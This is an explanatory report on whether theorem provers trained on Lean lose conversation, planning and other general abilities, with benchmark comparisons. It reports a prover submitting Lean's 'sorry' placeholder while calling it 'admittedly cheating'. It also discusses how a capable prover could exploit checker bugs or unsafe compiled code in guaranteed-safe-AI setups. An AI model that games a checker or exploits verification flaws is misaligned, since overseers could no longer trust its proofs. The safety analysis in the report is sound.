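# Measuring the General Capabilities of AI Models Specialized for Formal Proof

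## What a specialized prover is and why its other abilities matter

A specialized prover is a language model trained mainly to write proofs in a formal language, which is exact enough for a computer program to check every step. Nearly all recent provers started out as general-purpose models that could hold a conversation, draw up a plan, argue a case and answer some questions about themselves. The standard tests of a prover count the theorems it can prove and don't measure these other abilities. Proof training might have destroyed them, left them intact, or hidden them in a way that a little effort can reverse. Which of these happened matters for proposals to use provers as part of safe AI systems.

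### What Lean checks

Most current provers write in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and which is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after `:=` is the proof, which here only cites a fact from Lean's library. Lean's kernel, the small program that all trust in the proof depends on, compares what the cited fact establishes with the theorem's statement. The two match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof had cited `Nat.mul_comm a b`, the corresponding fact about multiplication, the kernel would have rejected it because that fact doesn't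 prove the statement. Longer proofs mostly consist of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "rewrite using this equation", but the kernel checks the finished proof in the same way.

A person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks at first like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it ever will. Milder mismatches are common in practice. Of the about 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

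A prover receives a statement and has to supply the proof that comes after `:=`. Some provers write the whole proof at once, often after reasoning at length in ordinary language. Others propose one tactic, receive Lean's response and then propose the next, while a search program keeps track of the branches. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of this second kind. In normal use, such a model outputs only tactics, so its output shows almost nothing about whether it can still do anything else.

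### From general model to prover

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover from mid-2025, shows the usual training sequence. The first stage is general pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from models that were already pretrained: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two of Alibaba's general-purpose models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The model that a prover is trained from is its parent model, and it is the natural baseline for measuring what the prover lost or gained.

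The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Lin and colleagues had an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, attempt a large set of statements and trained their model on the resulting proofs. They then added repair examples, in which the input includes a failed proof with Lean's error messages and the answer is a corrected proof. They drew further examples from problems near the limit of what the model could prove. For instance, when the model failed on a hard theorem, they extracted the unsolved subgoals from its attempt and used them as easier exercises. In total, the model trained on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples.

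The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model earns a reward when Lean accepts its attempt. The 32B model trained on about 67,000 distinct inputs. For half of them it had to write a complete proof, and for the other half it had to repair a failed one. Lin and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved sometimes, but no more than 75% of the time, since it learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. To encourage exploration, they also dropped the penalty that many RL recipes include for drifting away from the model as it stood before RL.

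After fine-tuning and again after RL, Lin and colleagues moved the model back toward the base model by averaging the trained weights θ with the base weights θ₀, giving (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ for some α between 0 and 1. They did this because late training had made the model's proofs less varied. It had become more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 32. No stage of the training rewarded good conversation or workable plans. Averaging may also have preserved some of the base model's general abilities, but this is a guess that can't be tested with scores on theorems.

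Other provers have similar origins. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 72-billion-parameter preview of Kimina-Prover from Qwen2.5-72B, and LongCat-Flash-Prover from the general LongCat-Flash family. Meituan, the Chinese company behind LongCat-Flash, also published scores for its prover's general abilities. What a prover could have lost through specialization depends on its starting model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, is a raw text predictor that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so a prover built on it cannot have lost an assistant's behavior.

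Specialized provers are sometimes trained from earlier provers. The model card for Mistral's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* lists an earlier Leanstral as the base model and places both in the Mistral Small 4 family. Comparing the two Leanstrals would miss any abilities already lost in the first round of Lean training. The useful baseline is the nearest general-purpose ancestor, here in the Mistral Small 4 family.

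Early provers had far fewer general abilities to lose. *LAMP* (2026) traces neural theorem proving with language models back to GPT-f, which generated single proof steps in a formal language called Metamath, and to HyperTree Proof Search, which added training on the results of the system's own searches. Both used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the pretraining data for HyperTree Proof Search consisted of mathematics papers. There was little reason to test such systems for an ability like negotiation, but it is worth testing in a prover whose parent model was trained on a large part of the public internet.

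### Why the breadth of a proof writer might matter

Much of the interest comes from a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a formal proof. Such proofs are very hard to find but comparatively easy to check, so an untrusted AI can search for them, and people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

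Some readers infer that the proof writer could be a narrow system and therefore less dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues make a version of this argument. They imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, can only add to a library of formal facts, and is trained only on mathematics and computer science. It would know little about the outside world and would never learn to communicate with people about other subjects, which would limit its potential to seek power.

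The argument holds for a model that never learned about the world, but current provers have learned about it. Goedel-Prover-V2 inherits whatever Qwen3 learned. If it is narrow, proof training must have removed or disabled some of what it inherited, and that claim needs separate evidence.

Others reply that the proof writer's general abilities matter less when a checker verifies its proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their guarantee would hold even for an AI that remains uninterpretable. Dalrymple (2024) planned on this basis in *Safeguarded AI*, which set out a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. The plan was to fine-tune a frontier model, which would already have broad abilities, to write the proofs. On this view, one may as well use the most capable model available and put the safety effort into the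 checker and the specification.

How far the reply succeeds depends on how secure the checker and the system around it are, and flaws have been found. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July describe a bug that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, including a false one. A separate checker did not have that bug but had previously had an unrelated one. Compiling Lean code also means running it. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, he first put them in a sandbox because, as he wrote on Xena, such code could in theory delete all his files. Even a secure checker can accept a valid proof of a theorem that was stated incorrectly.

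A model that can only prove theorems would be poorly placed to exploit any of these weaknesses, but being able to plan, write exploits and model its overseers would help. So the checker makes a prover's other abilities less important, but they still matter. They matter more when there are more ways for the prover's output to affect something other than the checker's verdict.

### Off-domain abilities, and what it means to have one

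From here on, an off-domain ability is one that lies outside mathematics, both formal and informal. The main examples are conversation, planning, persuasion and self-knowledge. Papers about provers often use "out-of-domain" for tasks that are still mathematical. Li and colleagues built OptProver by training an existing prover, BFS-Prover-V2, on the theory of optimization. They then used two "out-of-domain" benchmarks to check for catastrophic forgetting, a large drop in earlier abilities after training on new material. The benchmarks were MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, both in Lean.

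OptProver solved 31 ProofNet problems with a single attempt at each, up from its predecessor's 21, and its MiniF2F results held steady or improved slightly. By contrast, plain fine-tuning on formalized textbooks had made the same starting model worse at proving. Li and colleagues conclude that their model transfers without catastrophic forgetting, but the whole experiment took place inside Lean. They mean that the model still proves other kinds of theorem, and their result isn't evidence about how well it holds a conversation.

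The word "ability" is also ambiguous. A model can have an ability without showing it, and can show it on request without being inclined to use it otherwise. The first of these happens even in theorem proving, which is usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Lin and colleagues report that the 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 84.6% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and 90.2% with 8,192. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the number of attempts differs. Efforts to bring out an ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning, are called elicitation, and an ability that appears only under elicitation is called latent.

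The form of the answer can matter as much as the number of tries. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) cites results from a set of mathematical analysis problems on which several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary language but almost none in Lean. A grader who looked only at the Lean would have concluded that the models could not do the mathematics. The reverse problem arises with off-domain abilities. A prover that answers a request for advice with a block of Lean has not shown that it can advise, but it may still be able to. Goedel-Prover-V2 all but stopped calling software tools after its proof training, and its score alone could not show whether it had lost the ability to call them or only the tendency.

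Two terms mark that difference. A suppressed ability is one that the model no longer shows but that a small intervention brings back. An erased ability is gone, so that regaining it takes about as much training as learning it new. To put a number on a repair, one can divide what it restored by what the prover had lost:

recovery fraction = (repaired score − prover's score) / (parent's score − prover's score)

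If the parent scored 80 on some test, the prover 20 and the repaired prover 65, the repair recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, a fraction of 0.75. A high fraction after a very small repair suggests that the skill was suppressed. The same fraction after long retraining is much weaker evidence of this, because the model may have learned the skill again.

A model's ability to do something is separate from its inclination to do it. A model might write an excellent persuasive letter when asked but never try to persuade anyone unasked. Both matter for safety, but tests are better at finding abilities and inclinations than at ruling them out. Dalrymple makes this point about safety evaluations, which run a finite set of prompts. A bad result is good evidence of a problem, but a clean one gives very little confidence, since users may prompt the model in ways the test did not include. Similarly, a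 prover that gives a hundred replies in Lean may still be able to converse, and one fluent conversation would be enough to prove it.

### Provers and general models at the end of 2026

By late 2026, specialized models are no longer clearly the best at writing proofs, which makes all this less important. Xie and colleagues broke textbook solutions in mathematical analysis into single steps and turned each step into a small Lean theorem. They tested three provers and five general models on 280 of these theorems and on the 280 complete exercises the steps came from. The table shows the percentage each model solved within eight attempts.

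| Model | Kind | Single steps | Complete exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | general | 87.86 | 21.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 87.86 | 13.93 |
| Kimi-K3 | general | 81.07 | 8.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | general | 67.50 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | general | 65.00 | 3.21 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | prover | 39.64 | 5.71 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | prover | 39.29 | 7.14 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | prover | 35.71 | 4.29 |

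Every general model beats every prover by a wide margin on single steps, but two of the general models fall behind the best provers on complete exercises. The comparison is uneven because the provers have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2025, while the general models are far larger and a year newer. Xie and colleagues also capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, whereas Lin and colleagues had allowed Goedel-Prover-V2 30,000. These differences make the table poor evidence about whether proof training helps a model of a given size, though it is still decent evidence about which model to choose today.

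On that narrower question, *MathAdv* (2026) suggests the opposite. The base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older prover, solved 1.25% of its problems. This rose to 9.06% after supervised fine-tuning and 11.25% after reinforcement learning. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 21.88%, while the general models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 had only modest accuracy.

General models do better still inside an agent, a program that lets them plan, run Lean, study the errors and try again. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, without fine-tuning. *Numina-Lean-Agent*, which connects the coding agent Claude Code to Lean, also solved all 12. Its developers say in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, that this matches systems with heavy domain-specific fine-tuning. Lean's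 chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving that translated a compression library into Lean and then proved the code correct. Work on specialized provers has continued, though. Numina's developers count Axiom Prover among the fine-tuned systems, and Axiom, the company behind it, has since announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

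ARIA has already acted on the trend. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA would stop investing in specialized AI for its proof tools because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed capabilities anyway. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann puts the amount moved from fine-tuning to tools at £18 million.

This weakens the hope for a narrow proof writer. Anyone who wants the strongest proofs now will probably get them from a model that keeps all its general abilities, and will have to rely on the checker and on containment. But the effect of proof training is still just as interesting, because ARIA plans to release its proof tools openly so that frontier laboratories can train their next general models on them. Proof training would then be part of building general models as well as provers. The open provers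 are convenient for studying this effect because, in several cases, the weights of both the prover and its parent model are public, so anyone can give both the same test.

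## The view that proof training makes a model narrower

Very few researchers have given a prover and its parent model the same test outside Lean, and those few have mostly used mathematics problems. Their results are still the best evidence for the view that proof training makes a model lose some of its wider ability, and there is a plausible mechanism for such a loss. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, largely because it is hard to choose the right model to compare a prover with.

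### How a proof-only reward could do damage

*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. They argue that because the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, an insightful plan that ends in a syntax error gets no reward, while an ugly proof that compiles gets full reward. Lean also has strong automatic tactics, such as `omega`, which settles many claims about whole numbers, and `ring`, which verifies algebraic identities. A model can therefore get a lot of reward by splitting a goal into small pieces and running these tactics on each one. They argue that this habit displaces strategy and explanation and makes the model's reasoning worse.

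One of their examples is a contest problem about three consecutive positive whole numbers whose product is eight times their sum. The task is to prove that their squares add up to 77. A person might call the middle number b, write (b − 1)b(b + 1) = 24b, and conclude that b² = 25. Kimina-Prover's proof shows that the smallest number is at most 6 and then has Lean try each possible value. This proof is also valid and earns the same reward as the algebraic one.

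A solver can't try every case when there are infinitely many. Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. Liang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, propose a chain of intermediate results. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + f(0), and setting b = 0 then gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0). Combining these with the original equation gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0), so f(x) = cx + f(0) for some constant c. A last substitution leaves only c = 0 and c = 2, and the solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + k for any integer k.

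They then sampled three attempts from the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In the first, the model substituted about two dozen combinations of values into the equation and ran a simplification tactic on all the results. In the second, it tried to prove f(x) = 2x + f(0) without first showing that f is linear. In the third, it collected even more equations and used `omega` to try to finish the proof.

The contrast, though striking, doesn't show that training took anything away. Gemini is another company's model, and its prompt asked for a strategy made of meaningful steps and warned against trivial case splits. Testing DeepSeek's general models on the same problem would give better evidence about the effect of training, since they might have used brute force too. Three attempts are also very few, even if Liang and colleagues describe them as representative.

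The narrower claim that provers rely too much on automatic tactics has better support. Li (2025), in *Towards Large Formal Reasoning Models with Reinforcement Learning*, presented Kimina-Prover on behalf of its developers and listed filtering out proofs that rely too much on these tactics as future work. Liang and colleagues noticed a related tendency in the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. When they supplied lemmas it had already proved, it tended to ignore them and start from scratch. The general models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the lemmas much better, so they wrote the final proofs. The combined system solved five IMO problems from 2000 or later, a set on which no open prover had reported any success. That may only show that o3 and Gemini were stronger models.

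All of this concerns how provers write Lean. A model could rely on brute force in Lean and still explain things well in English. The mechanism affects other abilities only if the model carries habits learned in Lean into answers where nobody asked for Lean.

### Kimina-Prover on ordinary mathematics

In one test of this spillover, Liang and colleagues compared a small prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which they identify as its base model. The questions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students. With suitable prompting, the prover still wrote good solutions in ordinary language, so answering in Lean does not fully explain its scores. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

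| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 attempt | 83.6 | 78.7 | −4.9 |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 16.7 | 11.0 | −5.7 |
| AIME 2024, 4 attempts | 33.3 | 24.1 | −9.2 |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 43.3 | 32.0 | −11.3 |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7 | 40.9 | −5.8 |

Every row shows a loss, but the four AIME rows all come from the same 30 problems. A difference of 5.7 points is less than two problems, and 11.3 points is less than four. The two models' scores may also have been calculated differently. Qwen's AIME scores correspond to exactly 5, 10, 13 and 14 problems, as a single run would produce. The prover's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems (11.0% is 3.3 problems), which suggests they are averages over many runs. If each Qwen score comes from a single run, one lucky answer would have raised it by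 3.3 points.

The MATH result is more solid, but how much more depends on which test set Liang and colleagues used. They write only "MATH", which could mean the full test set of 5,000 problems or the popular subset of 500. The 4.9-point gap is about two standard errors on the subset and more than six on the full set.

The measured loss also depends on the test set-up. The model card for *MathMind*, another mathematics model, lists the same Qwen model at 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 79.8% on the 500-problem subset. Against those scores, the prover would be only 2.3 points behind on AIME and 1.1 on MATH. The card comes from an individual developer, and a fair comparison would need both models tested under the same conditions. Still, the baseline's score alone changes by 3 or 4 points between set-ups, which is most of the supposed loss.

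Even if the loss is real, this experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it. The model card, Project Numina's *Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B*, describes the model as a distillation of the larger Kimina-Prover-Preview, which means supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's outputs. The developers applied reinforcement learning to the larger model. Supervised fine-tuning can lower other scores by itself, even when the examples are informal mathematics. The larger model's training also wasn't purely about proofs. According to Li, the developers mixed in informal mathematical reasoning during reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the model's reflection.

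The prover's parent model is also in some doubt. The family tree on Project Numina's card lists Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, as the base, but the tree may show only the earliest ancestor. The card for *BFS-Prover-V2* names Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base in its text, while its tree also shows Qwen2.5-7B. So Liang and colleagues could be right about the parent. If they are wrong, the Instruct model had extra training in answering mathematics questions that the prover's parent never had, and part of the gap comes from that training rather than from any ability the prover lost. The prover is probably a little worse at ordinary mathematics than the Instruct model, but the reason is unclear.

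### Mathematicians grade the informal proofs

In November 2025, *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, which asks models to write Lean proofs for problems in abstract and commutative algebra. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honors exams or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and the provers all worked out a proof in ordinary language before translating it into Lean, so the two parts could be graded separately.

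The graders were PhDs and postdoctoral researchers in algebra. They read a reference proof, identified the model's final argument, and gathered whatever supported it from the rest of the output. They ignored the Lean code. The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct informal proof in one attempt and the percentage with a valid Lean proof in 64 attempts.

| Model | FATE-H, informal | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, informal | FATE-X, Lean |
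|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The provers are slightly ahead in Lean and far behind in ordinary language, as we would expect if proof training made them narrower. For comparison, PhD students and postdocs working on five problems in two and a half hours solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems they received.

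Jiang and colleagues trace the difference to what they call effective reflection, the ability to find a flaw in an argument, diagnose it and repair it. R1 sometimes did this, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mostly switched to another approach instead. One problem was to prove that no group with 56 elements is simple, meaning that every such group has a normal subgroup other than the trivial one and itself. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found the standard argument, in which a count leaves exactly eight elements, enough for only one Sylow 2-subgroup, which must then be normal. It dropped this argument, tried another, missed a counting error there, and ended up back where it started. On a different problem it submitted `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and its output described this as "admittedly cheating". That looks like what a model trained to satisfy a checker would do, although a properly built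 reward gives nothing for `sorry`.

But the comparison with R1 has a serious flaw. R1, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 all descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base. On the informal part of FATE-H, V3 scored 40%, almost the same as the prover's 39%, and R1 scored 32 points higher than the prover and 31 points higher than V3. So most of the gap between R1 and the prover probably reflects what R1 gained from its training in reasoning, and is weak evidence of what the prover lost.

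In family terms, R1 is the prover's sibling and V3-Base is its parent. The gap between a prover and a sibling mixes two changes:

prover − sibling = (prover − parent) − (sibling − parent)

A large gap can therefore appear even if the prover has lost no capabilities. The sibling comparison does show what the same starting model could have become with different training, which is useful for deciding how to train it.

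V3 is another sibling of the prover, with its own training as an assistant, so it is only a stand-in for their shared parent, V3-Base. Jiang and colleagues report no grade for V3-Base, which might do badly anyway because it is a raw text predictor. They also report no informal grades for any close relative of Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover. With only 100 problems, the margin of error on the difference between V3 and the prover is about 14 points either way, so the comparison could easily miss a real loss of ten points. Jiang and colleagues ask whether the prover's weak reflection is a side effect of its specialized training, and leave the question for future work.

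The request for Lean also complicates the comparison. On FATE-X, 33% of R1's informal proofs were correct when the prompt asked for Lean. This rose to 39% when the prompt gave the same formal statement but asked only for an informal proof, and to 43% when the problem was also in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues ran this check only on R1, so we don't know how much the provers would have gained. The main prompts also asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 for a detailed proof plan before the code, but asked R1 for careful step-by-step reasoning. A plan can reasonably leave out steps that a grader expects in a proof.

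The Lean scores are also out of date. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), which announces a newer specialized prover, reports 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X. Leanstral must be finding workable arguments to write valid proofs of that many problems, whether or not it can explain those arguments well in English. This counts against the strongest version of the argument from proof-only rewards, that such training leaves a model with shallow tactics that fail on hard problems.

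### The same model before and after proof training

*MathAdv*, published in August 2026, comes closest to a proper comparison with the parent. It contains 321 problems from 13 areas of mathematics, many of which also come in versions that need no Lean. Eighty-one have a direct-answer version, where the answer is a number or formula, and 293 have a multiple-choice question about which theorem or strategy would help most. One problem, for example, concerns a random walk that stops on reaching either of two boundaries. The answer to the direct-answer version is the expected stopping time. The multiple-choice version lists five results from probability theory, and the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem.

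| Model | Direct answer (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 25.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after SFT | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after SFT and RL | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 82.9 |

The first three rows show one model over the course of its proof training. Its correct direct answers rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while its multiple-choice score fell by about 20 points, so the same training seems to have helped one informal skill and hurt another. The entire drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then raised the score slightly. This does not fit well with Liang and colleagues' view that the reward is to blame.

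Goedel-Prover-SFT was fine-tuned from the same DeepSeek base on a different collection of proofs, and it got only 4 of the 81 direct answers right. The base had got 21 right, and the other prover got 26 after supervised fine-tuning. The details of the training evidently matter a great deal, and a model can learn to write Lean without getting worse at informal answers. Another model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, proved 13.1% of the theorems in Lean, more than DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 did after reinforcement learning, and still scored 64.0% on the multiple-choice questions.

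*MathAdv* also provides a rough check on noise, because it lists the reinforcement-trained DeepSeek prover both with and without a search program that helps it find proofs. The search program shouldn't help a model choose between five theorems, yet the entry with it scores about five points higher on both informal tasks, so differences of that size probably mean little. The fall in multiple choice is four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the rise in direct answers is less certain.

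The fall is harder to interpret because the format was strict. A model had to return a single letter in parentheses within 2,048 tokens, and the grading accepted only an exact match. R1 scored below the DeepSeek prover's base model on this task, which probably doesn't reflect their relative mathematical knowledge. R1 tends to reason at length (its outputs on FATE-H averaged over 10,000 tokens), so it may often have reached the token limit before answering. A prover that began writing Lean would also fail, even if it knew the theorem. Goedel-Prover-SFT scored 21.2%, about what guessing among five options would give. It may have picked letters almost at random, or answered only some of the questions and done better than chance on those.

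Another experiment in *MathAdv* turned the multiple-choice questions and their correct answers into plain-language hints and added them to the Lean prompts. The hints helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and R1 prove more theorems, but they substantially reduced the scores of Goedel-Prover-SFT and its sister model Goedel-Prover-DPO. This fits with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's tendency to ignore lemmas, and it suggests that some provers work well only with prompts like those in their training. One would have to compare the effect of irrelevant text of the same length to know whether the provers failed to use the hints or were thrown off by the extra text.

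General models are also sensitive to how a problem is presented. Experts rewrote 30 problems to look quite different but require the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form, and R1, a general model, did the same with four. Neither model solved any problem only in its rewritten form. These numbers are too small to show whether one model is more sensitive than the other.

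### From mathematics to everything else

Together, these experiments make it likely that some kinds of proof training damage some informal mathematical skills, and the fall in multiple-choice performance is the clearest case. But they tested only informal mathematics, which is very close to what provers train on. The effect on more distant abilities, such as conversation and persuasion, could be larger or smaller. Many provers reason in ordinary language before they write Lean, which gives them regular practice in informal mathematics but not in these other abilities, so the others could have suffered more. However, a mathematics question looks much like the prompts that a prover has learned to answer with Lean. A request for help planning a trip doesn't, so proof training might have left the model's old way of answering it mostly intact. Goedel-Prover-V2 almost stopped making tool calls,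 so at least one change did reach beyond mathematics, but using software tools is still very different from conversation or persuasion.

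## The view that proof training can leave general ability intact

A prover may be narrower than its parent because of how it was trained, rather than because it was trained on Lean proofs. The developers may have left everything except mathematics out of the training data, set the learning rate too high, or used supervised fine-tuning where reinforcement learning would have done less damage. On this view, a developer who wants a prover that can still do other things can probably train one. The evidence comes from one very large prover and from many experiments on models trained on something other than Lean.

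### A prover with general data in the mix

The best example is the model that the Meituan LongCat Team described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (March 2026). It has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active per token. It solves 97.1% of MiniF2F with 72 attempts per problem, so it didn't keep its general abilities at the expense of proving. Alongside the Lean data, the team trained it on conversation, science, coding, tool use, search, general knowledge and safety. Some of this data came directly from the training data of LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, Meituan's general reasoning model, because the team wanted the prover to match that model outside Lean. The table gives all the general scores they published, as percentages.

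| Test | What it covers | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | LongCat-Flash-Prover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | contest mathematics | 99.6 | 97.7 | −1.9 |
| HMMT-25 | contest mathematics | 93.4 | 90.8 | −2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | olympiad mathematics | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| AMO-Bench, English | olympiad mathematics | 61.6 | 62.2 | +0.6 |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | olympiad mathematics | 56.8 | 57.3 | +0.5 |
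| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 82.8 | 81.8 | −1.0 |
| OJBench | contest programming | 42.2 | 41.8 | −0.4 |

The average falls from 74.4 to 73.5. The team concludes that formal training weakens informal reasoning somewhat but considers the loss acceptable. Some of the loss may be noise, since the drop on AIME-25 is little more than half a problem out of 30.

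The prover and LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 were both developed from the same partly trained LongCat base. As with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and R1, the comparison therefore includes everything the other model gained from its separate training. The prover still averaged within a point of LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 on these eight tests, so it must have improved on their shared base by almost as much. That is a better result on these tests than matching the base would have been.

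The two models are unusually closely related, though. The general model already had some formal ability, and it generated many of the proofs used in the prover's initial training. The team also didn't train a version without the general data, so we can't tell how much that data helped.

The bigger gap is that the team trained the model on conversation and general tool use but published no score for either. Five of the eight rows are mathematics, and the other three are science and programming. The prover's ability to call Lean while it works provides some indirect evidence about tool use. With the same budget of 32 attempts, its score on PutnamBench, a set of formalized Putnam problems, rose from 4.9% without these calls to 10.4% with them. Goedel-Prover-V2 had almost stopped calling tools, but LongCat's proof training consisted partly of tool calls. This shows that a prover can keep a skill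 that its training exercises, but checking a proof with Lean is very different from using tools for a task such as booking a flight.

Leanstral 1.5 also seems to have kept much of its general ability. According to Mistral's model card, it accepts images as well as text, calls tools, and lets the user switch its reasoning on or off. In the card's sample tool call, a user asks the model to run some Lean code, and it returns a well-formed request to the right tool. The card gives no scores for these features, however, and the model can accept images because of its architecture, which doesn't show how well it still interprets them.

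The card also includes a sample conversation in which the model explains how to describe a counter in Lean. The model defines a relation that links each number n only to n + 1. It then states that 0 is linked to every positive number and calls the proof trivial. The statement is false, because 0 is linked only to 1. The sample shows that Leanstral can still write readable English about Lean, but not that its explanations are as good as they were before proof training.

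### Two ways to teach the same mathematics

We have to look outside Lean for a controlled comparison of training methods. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained models only on informal mathematics, with solutions in ordinary language. Their results therefore apply to provers only by analogy, but they tested abilities much further from mathematics than the prover papers have.

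The researchers started every training run from Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw text predictor, and used the same set of roughly 47,000 problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. They made one set with the larger model's "thinking" mode on, so that each solution began with long deliberation, and another with it off. For RL, the 14B model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

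The next tests need little reasoning. CoQA tests question answering in a dialogue about a passage, MC-TACO tests common sense about time, IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, and HaluEval measures whether it can tell facts from made-up claims. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
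| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Average of these four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning on thinking solutions cut the average score on non-reasoning tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it and also produced the best mathematics scores. If the same held for Lean, a developer could train a strong prover without weakening its other abilities.

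Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a transferability index, which compares the change outside mathematics with the change inside it. For each test, they divide the change in score by the base model's score. They then average these relative changes over each group of tests:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative change outside mathematics) / (average relative change in mathematics)

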